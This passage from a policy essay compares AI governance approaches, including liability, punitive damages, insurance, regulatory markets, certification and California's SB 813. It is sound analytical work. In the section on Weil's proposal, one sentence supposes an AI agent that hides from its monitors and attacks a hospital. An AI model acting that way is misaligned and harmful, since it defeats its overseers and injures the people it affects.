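SB 53 requires a more limited review. Developers must update their safety frameworks every year, as Brookings explains, and from 2027 the state must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents they report. The summaries will give outsiders some data on incidents, but a company's review of its own framework does not test whether the state enforces the law well.

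### When results are not the issue

A test works only if a good institution and a bad one would behave differently during it. If Daniel fears that officials will behave well for five years and then use their power against a president's critics, early successes are equally likely whether the institution is good or bad. Each success multiplies his odds by 1, so even a hundred would leave him at 0.2. An office that knows the five checks can also concentrate on passing them.

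Evidence about an institution's motives comes from occasions when it had something to lose by doing the right thing. Daniel would learn more from seeing an office block a model from a company close to the president than from fifty routine approvals. Few such occasions arise, and an office can't create them to improve its reputation.

For some people, evidence about how an institution behaves would be irrelevant. A libertarian who objects to anyone having the power to license models would still object if the licensing office behaved well. Two people who disagree about whether profit is an acceptable motive will interpret the same honest conduct by a company differently. People who disagree about such principles can save time by saying so instead of debating the history of the FDA.

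When people distrust an institution's motives, limits on its power may increase their trust more than a good record does. Slovic's participants gained more trust from the local board's authority to close the plant than from news that the plant had run for five years without problems. The board's power to stop the managers could reassure participants even if their opinion of the managers did not change.

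## Liability, insurance and regulatory markets as policies that need less trust

Daniel distrusts the licensing office, and he may never change his mind even if the office builds a good record. To avoid this problem, some researchers would give the decisions to juries, insurers, or private inspectors who compete for business. All of these policies still rely on somebody's judgement, and several still rely on officials.

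### Punitive damages for near misses

American law already lets people sue a company whose carelessness injures them, but the threat of a lawsuit works only if the company could pay. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is about to release a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10 million people. If a life is worth $10 million, a little less than American agencies assume, the disaster would cost $100 trillion and the expected harm is $10 billion. The company can't lose more than the $500 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is only $50 million, and lawsuits give it no reason to spend more than that on prevention. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it couldn't pay for the harm it may cause.

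Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a remedy in 2024. Because nobody could collect compensation after a true catastrophe, Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would make companies pay for the risk earlier, through punitive damages in cases where the harm was small. It would work like this:

1. A model causes a harm that a court can compensate, in a way that suggests it could have done something far worse.
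2. The jury awards the victim ordinary compensation, C.
3. The jury estimates N, the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, and T, the total compensation the company could expect to owe for smaller harms.
4. It adds punitive damages, P, in proportion to the victim's share of the smaller harms:

P = N × C / T

Suppose the $500 billion company could expect to owe $100 million for smaller harms, and its model then does $2 million of damage by breaking into a hospital's computers. The hospital would receive $2 million in compensation. Because that is 2% of the expected $100 million, it would also receive 2% of the catastrophe's $10 billion expected cost, or $200 million, in punitive damages. If smaller harms add up to the expected $100 million, punitive damages add up to the full $10 billion.

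The company now has a reason to reduce the risk of the catastrophe itself, because spending $1 billion to halve its probability would save $5 billion in expected punitive damages. Halving only the smaller harms would save $50 million in compensation but nothing in punitive damages, because T would fall too and each award would double. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil notes that this incentive fails if a company eliminates the smaller harms entirely, because it would then face no lawsuits and pay nothing, however dangerous its model remained.

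That weakness is serious because small accidents also warn of larger ones. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that liability might push companies to eliminate these warning shots without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore make the award depend heavily on how closely the harm is tied to that risk. An agent that hides from its monitors and attacks a hospital would cost its developer far more than a chatbot that invents a legal citation. Companies would also have a strong reason to conceal a $2 million accident that might cost them $202 million, so they would probably need to be legally required to report incidents.

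It also works only if near misses are fairly common. If the chance of any lawsuit were 1 in 50, the award would have to be $500 billion to create an expected liability of $10 billion, and the company would again be unable to pay.

### What juries and judges would have to do

A juror hears only one case, so an industry can't win her over through years of lobbying or the prospect of a job. Daniel might trust her more than a federal office. But to estimate N, she would have to estimate how dangerous AI is. After weeks of discussion in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the worried group's estimate was still about 200 times the sceptics'. If the hospital's $200 million award reflected the worried group's view, jurors who agreed with the sceptics would award $1 million. Jurors would face the same unsettled dispute over AI risk, and most of the expert witnesses would have worked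 for the companies or depended on them for access to models.

Judges would have to cooperate too. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the hospital's award is 100 times the compensation. In 2007 it added that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case, which is close to what Weil's formula does.

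In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies two gaps in current law. Victims must prove negligence, and punitive damages are hard to obtain. He would close the first gap with strict liability, under which a company pays for harm it causes even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares AI developers to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger, who already have to pay for injuries whatever precautions they took. Victims would no longer need to find out what happened inside the company, which holds nearly all the evidence.

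*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to three researchers who think liability has a limited ability to govern frontier risks and should mostly fill gaps until Congress creates proper regulation. Weil thinks liability addresses the core problem directly. He also reports that most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt that AI could be catastrophic or that legislators would pass the proposals. If so, disagreement over liability depends at least as much on beliefs about AI as on trust in courts.

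### Relying on the law that already exists

Other people who trust courts want no new law at all. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson defends "doing less". He argues that people greet a new technology with wonder, then fear it, then legislate, as they did with the printing press, film, comic books and video games. The resulting laws are often outdated within a few years, because agencies face so many procedural hurdles that they avoid revising their rules. Such laws also hurt small firms. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there.

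Dickinson would rely on the general rules that cover injuries, contracts, property and crime. If an AI agent empties someone's bank account, a judge can apply the existing law of fraud and negligence, and later judges can adjust the principle as they see more cases. This approach doesn't require anyone to predict what AI will do, and it creates no agency for the industry to capture.

Leaving the law as it is requires the least new power of any policy here. It suits harms that happen often and leave survivors, but it is poorly suited to catastrophes. Judges learn from cases, so they would need several disasters to refine a rule about disasters, and Dickinson's examples, like Cochrane's, are all technologies that people survived. It would also keep the two gaps Weil describes. A hospital that sued after an attack would have to trace it to a particular model and then show that the developer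 had fallen below a standard of care that no court has yet defined. Dickinson and Weil both trust judges but disagree about whether judges' existing tools are enough.

### How insurance could price the danger

Punitive damages can't deter a company beyond what it can pay, so Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance. In February 2026, Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he would propose insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

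Suppose the law requires each developer to carry $10 billion of cover. An insurer examines two developers and thinks one has a 1 percent chance of causing a full payout each year and the other a 0.25 percent chance. Ignoring costs and profit, it would charge them $100 million and $25 million a year. The riskier company could save $75 million a year by becoming as safe as the other, so it has a reason to improve before anyone is hurt. Insurers can also refuse cover to companies that won't accept inspections. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has inspected the boilers it insures since the 1860s, when boiler explosions killed many people.

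Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, but insurers have no past AI catastrophes to learn from. If developers of the most capable models have together operated for 30 company-years without a catastrophe, the annual risk per company could still be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 percent. The fair annual premium for $10 billion of cover could therefore be close to zero or close to $1 billion.

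Insurers also depend on losses happening independently. If 10,000 businesses each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million to an AI failure in a given year, and the failures are unrelated, their insurer pays about $10 million a year and can plan for it. If the businesses all use the same model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years, but about one year in a thousand it owes $10 billion all at once.

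Insurers' recent behaviour fits this worry. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. Berkley's wording would have excluded claims over almost any use of AI, while AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American insurance industry, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

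Other insurers saw a new market in AI risks. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London began selling cover for losses caused by AI products that perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. These policies cover ordinary commercial losses. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, which is 0.0003 percent of the $100 trillion disaster in the earlier example.

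An insurer's refusal to cover AI shows that it can't price the risk, which doesn't mean that the risk is high. But if the law made cover compulsory and nobody would sell it, developers could not release their models. Insurers would then be running the kind of licensing system that a libertarian might have supported compulsory insurance to avoid. A market optimist may still prefer insurers to officials because insurers lose money whether they overestimate or underestimate a risk. But an insurer with a $10 billion policy limit has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $20 billion or $100 trillion.

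### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when companies wouldn't build nuclear reactors without protection from lawsuits and insurers wouldn't sell enough cover. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 required $60 million of private insurance per reactor, added $500 million from the government and capped liability at the combined $560 million. A federal study that year had estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, so $560 million would have covered 8 percent of the property damage.

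Congress later replaced the government's share with a pool funded by reactor owners. Each site now buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every American reactor contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, victims depend on Congress, which has promised to consider further action. Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at nearly $200 billion.

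The pool gives every owner a reason to worry about safety at the others' plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. AI developers might watch one another more closely if each had to help pay for a rival's disaster. But even if five of them owed $20 billion each, the pool would cover only a thousandth of the damage from a $100 trillion catastrophe.

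The Act offers little support for replacing regulators with insurance, because reactors also needed a federal licence. Libertarians can call the cap a subsidy, since the industry doesn't pay for its worst accidents, and progressives can object that it protects companies at the victims' expense.

### Private regulators that government licenses

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark would keep regulation compulsory but let private firms do most of it. They published a first version of the idea in 2019, and in *Regulatory Markets* they set out this design:

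1. The government chooses the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions approved by a bank's AI or a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve that outcome.
3. The law makes each company buy oversight from a licensed regulator.
4. The private regulators write detailed requirements, monitor their customers and penalise violations. One that oversees banks might build software that continually samples their transactions.
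5. The government audits the private regulators and sets rules that keep them competing.

Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets to fix two problems. Officials struggle to turn goals into technical rules quickly, and industry bodies that write technical standards make choices about fairness and risk that voters never approved. In a regulatory market, elected governments would make those choices and competing private regulators would find ways to carry them out. A regulator could work in many countries, with a licence from each.

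Daniel would then need officials who can measure results, instead of officials who understand AI as well as its developers do. Results are easier to measure for fraud than for catastrophe. A government can count fraudulent transactions every month and withdraw a bad private regulator's licence. But a regulator that never looks for dangerous abilities in a model would have the same perfect record as a good one until a disaster happened.

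Credit rating agencies came close to being a regulatory market, and failed badly. From 1975 American officials recognised certain agencies, and many rules relied on their ratings to decide which bonds banks and other investors could hold. The companies issuing the bonds paid for the ratings and could take their business to another agency. In 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given that rating that year. The agencies also assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once, so corruption isn't the only explanation. But an agency that questioned that assumption would have lost customers to its competitors.

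A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a partial remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. The auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories polluted less. But someone had to assign the auditors and recheck their work, so the remedy returned some responsibility to a public authority.

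### Paying overseers to be vigilant

Overseers can also fail when nobody bribes or pressures them, because the way they earn money discourages good work. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market in which private regulators choose whether to invest in good testing. A regulator that doesn't invest never catches a careless company, and AI companies see the regulator's choice before they decide whether to be careful.

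Suppose good testing costs a regulator $1 million for each company it oversees and catches 80 percent of reckless companies. The government could pay a bounty of $5 million for every reckless company caught. A good regulator would then expect to earn $3 million from overseeing a reckless company (0.8 × $5 million − $1 million). But a company that sees it has a good regulator will behave safely, so the regulator collects no bounty and loses the $1 million it spent on testing. Regulators can avoid that loss by not testing, so they stop investing in it, and companies become reckless again.

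Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. If the payment is $5 million and good testing costs $1 million, a good regulator earns $4 million for overseeing a safe company. A bad regulator, whose customers are reckless, loses its $5 million if the government discovers what it missed. If the government discovers a share d of these failures, the bad regulator expects to earn 5 × (1 − d) million dollars, so good testing is more profitable when d is above 0.2. With a payment of $2 million, d would have to be above 0.5.

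In this simplified version of their model, the system still depends on trust in the state. If Daniel thinks officials would discover only one failure in ten, the payment would have to exceed $10 million. Larger payments can therefore make up for some lack of official vigilance, but Bova and colleagues warn that generous payments can slow companies down when the risk is low, so they recommend them only where AI could do great harm to outsiders. In their simulation of 50 regulators and 50 AI companies that learn by imitating one another, regulatory markets balanced safety against over-regulation better than direct government regulation did when the risks were uncertain. However, only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the simulation assumes that the government can force every company to take part.

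### Certification in return for legal protection

Dean Ball's proposal for private governance is voluntary. A developer could join a private body authorised by the government, which would check that the developer meets a higher standard of care than the law requires. In return, the developer would get a safe harbor, which is protection from some lawsuits. In Ball's version, it would cover injuries and property losses that customers cause by misusing a model, but not claims under civil rights or consumer protection law.

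Ball would have the private bodies oversee the whole company, including its internal models and research practices. He argues that a rule based on a model's size goes out of date quickly and that developers now change their models almost weekly. Several bodies would compete on cost, methods and standards. They could also compete by being lax, and Ball includes safeguards against this. One possible safeguard is that all of a body's customers would lose their protection if it lost its authorisation, so developers would avoid bodies with a poor reputation.

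A safe harbor is valuable to developers only if they fear lawsuits. A developer that expects to pay $200 million a year over customers' misuse would pay $50 million for certification, but one that expects to pay $20 million would not. So a voluntary system that appeals to people who dislike regulation depends on courts willing to punish developers severely.

Ball's proposal also conflicts with Weil's formula. Suppose a customer uses a certified model to make a pathogen that sickens 20 people and then dies out. The victims could collect punitive damages under Weil's proposal for the pandemic that might have happened, but the developer would owe them nothing under Ball's. A case like the Hugging Face attack, in which no customer misused anything, seems to fall outside Ball's protection, so the two proposals could coexist for accidents caused by the AI itself.

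To progressives, the safe harbor looks like immunity that a company buys from a firm it has hired. Ball's supporters can answer that victims get little from uncertain lawsuits today, and that preventing harm is better than compensating for it. This answer is good if the certifiers are strict. But a certificate can also lead others to check less carefully, as the FAA's delegation of work on the 737 MAX to Boeing showed.

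### What California enacted in September 2026

California's SB 813 began as a proposal very close to Ball's. Its sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his framework. As Pillsbury explained, the first version would have let private organisations certify models and made certification a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage, unless the harm came from intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this provision "civil immunity". Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the bill for managing risk without heavy-handed regulation, but urged caution about who would certify that companies were acting in good faith.

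Legislators then weakened the safe harbor and finally dropped it, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

| Version | Who would oversee the private bodies | What certification or an audit does in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| First AI version, March 2025 | Attorney general | Gives the developer a defence |
| Next revision | Attorney general | Courts presume reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise |
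| June 2026 | A new state commission | No safe harbor |
| Final law, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case |

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor work. An organisation may accept payment from the company it assesses, but the amount can't depend on the result. Under the law, no developer has to hire one.

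Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day, September 9. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, anyone selling audits of companies' compliance with state AI law must register. Auditors may not check their own work or seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Licensed accountants satisfy most of the standards by following their profession's rules, and their board investigates complaints about them.

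The law requires auditors to give their report to the company but doesn't require anyone to publish it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), Anthropic's federal proposal of June 2026 would have evaluators publish their own review of a developer's risk report, including any disagreement about the level of risk.

Two proposals inspired California's SB 813, but it does not require companies to buy oversight, as Hadfield and Clark's market would, or reward them for buying it, as Ball's scheme would. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls it a voluntary framework. Developers may still use it to impress customers, insurers or juries. The November proposals from Newsom's panel would build on it by making checks compulsory.

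### Do these policies bring the camps together?

The votes suggest that SB 813 appealed to people who distrust different institutions. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the bill passed the state senate by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026, and that the final version passed in August by 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the senate. In July, technology trade associations still opposed the bill, which at that point created a new commission, although it already required nobody to undergo an audit. The nearly unanimous votes came after legislators removed the commission and the safe harbor that progressives disliked, so they are weak evidence that people who distrust different institutions would support a private overseer with real power.

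Liability has attracted an unusual alliance of progressives who want companies to pay and conservatives who distrust both Big Tech and federal agencies, and Hawley and Murphy are sponsoring a bill together. Market optimists are less supportive, and the arguments over SB 1047 showed how strongly open-source developers fear paying for what other people do with their models. People worried about China can also object that American courts would have trouble collecting from a Chinese developer, so the costs would fall mainly on American ones.

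Compulsory regulatory markets divide people in another way. A libertarian may see little difference between needing a government licence and needing approval from a firm that holds one. A progressive may see self-governance with an added fee. The policy best suits people who think officials have good motives but poor technical skills, because officials choose the goals and licensed firms are paid to work out the methods. It offers Daniel less because his main complaint is about motives.

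Ball and Kokotajlo found something they could both support. In October 2024, weeks after the two had taken opposite sides on SB 1047, they published a joint essay in TIME about transparency. They proposed that frontier developers should:

- tell the public when a model in development reaches a major new capability;
- publish the goals and rules they train their models to follow;
- publish their arguments for why their models are safe, along with the risks they see;
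- let employees report concerns without retaliation.

None of this gives an official the power to stop a model, so it would do little harm if it failed. Suppose, for illustration, that such rules would remove 5 percent of a 10 percent risk if they worked and add 0.05 percentage points if they failed. The trust needed would be only about 0.09, and both Ruth and Daniel would support them. But Ruth would expect the risk to fall from 10 percent to about 9.7 percent, compared with 8.2 percent under the licensing bill, and Daniel would expect it to fall only to about 9.9 percent. They can agree on transparency partly because it does so little by itself. It may be more valuable for the evidence it produces, since a company's required disclosure of a dangerous capability could change either one's estimate of the danger.

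### Whom each policy asks people to trust

| Policy | People must trust | To do what | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Judges and juries | Apply general rules to AI after harm occurs | Victims can't prove negligence, or nobody survives to sue |
| Weil's punitive damages | Juries, expert witnesses and appeal judges | Estimate the risk of a catastrophe that didn't happen | Awards vary wildly, or companies hide near misses |
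| Compulsory insurance | Insurers, and the officials who set the required cover | Price a risk that has no history | Nobody sells cover, or premiums are guesses |
| A Price–Anderson cap and pool | Rival companies and Congress | Watch one another, and help victims above the cap | The public bears the cost of the worst disasters |
| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market | Private regulators and the officials who audit them | Find dangers, and notice when a regulator misses one | Companies choose lax regulators, as bond issuers could |
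| Ball's opt-in certification | Certifiers, and courts strict enough to make protection worth having | Hold developers to a higher standard | The safe harbor becomes immunity |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Companies, auditors and a state agency | Ask for audits, conduct them honestly and remove bad auditors | Developers don't ask |
| Ball and Kokotajlo's transparency rules | Companies, their employees and outside readers | Report truthfully, and act on what the reports reveal | Reports are vague, or nobody can act on them |
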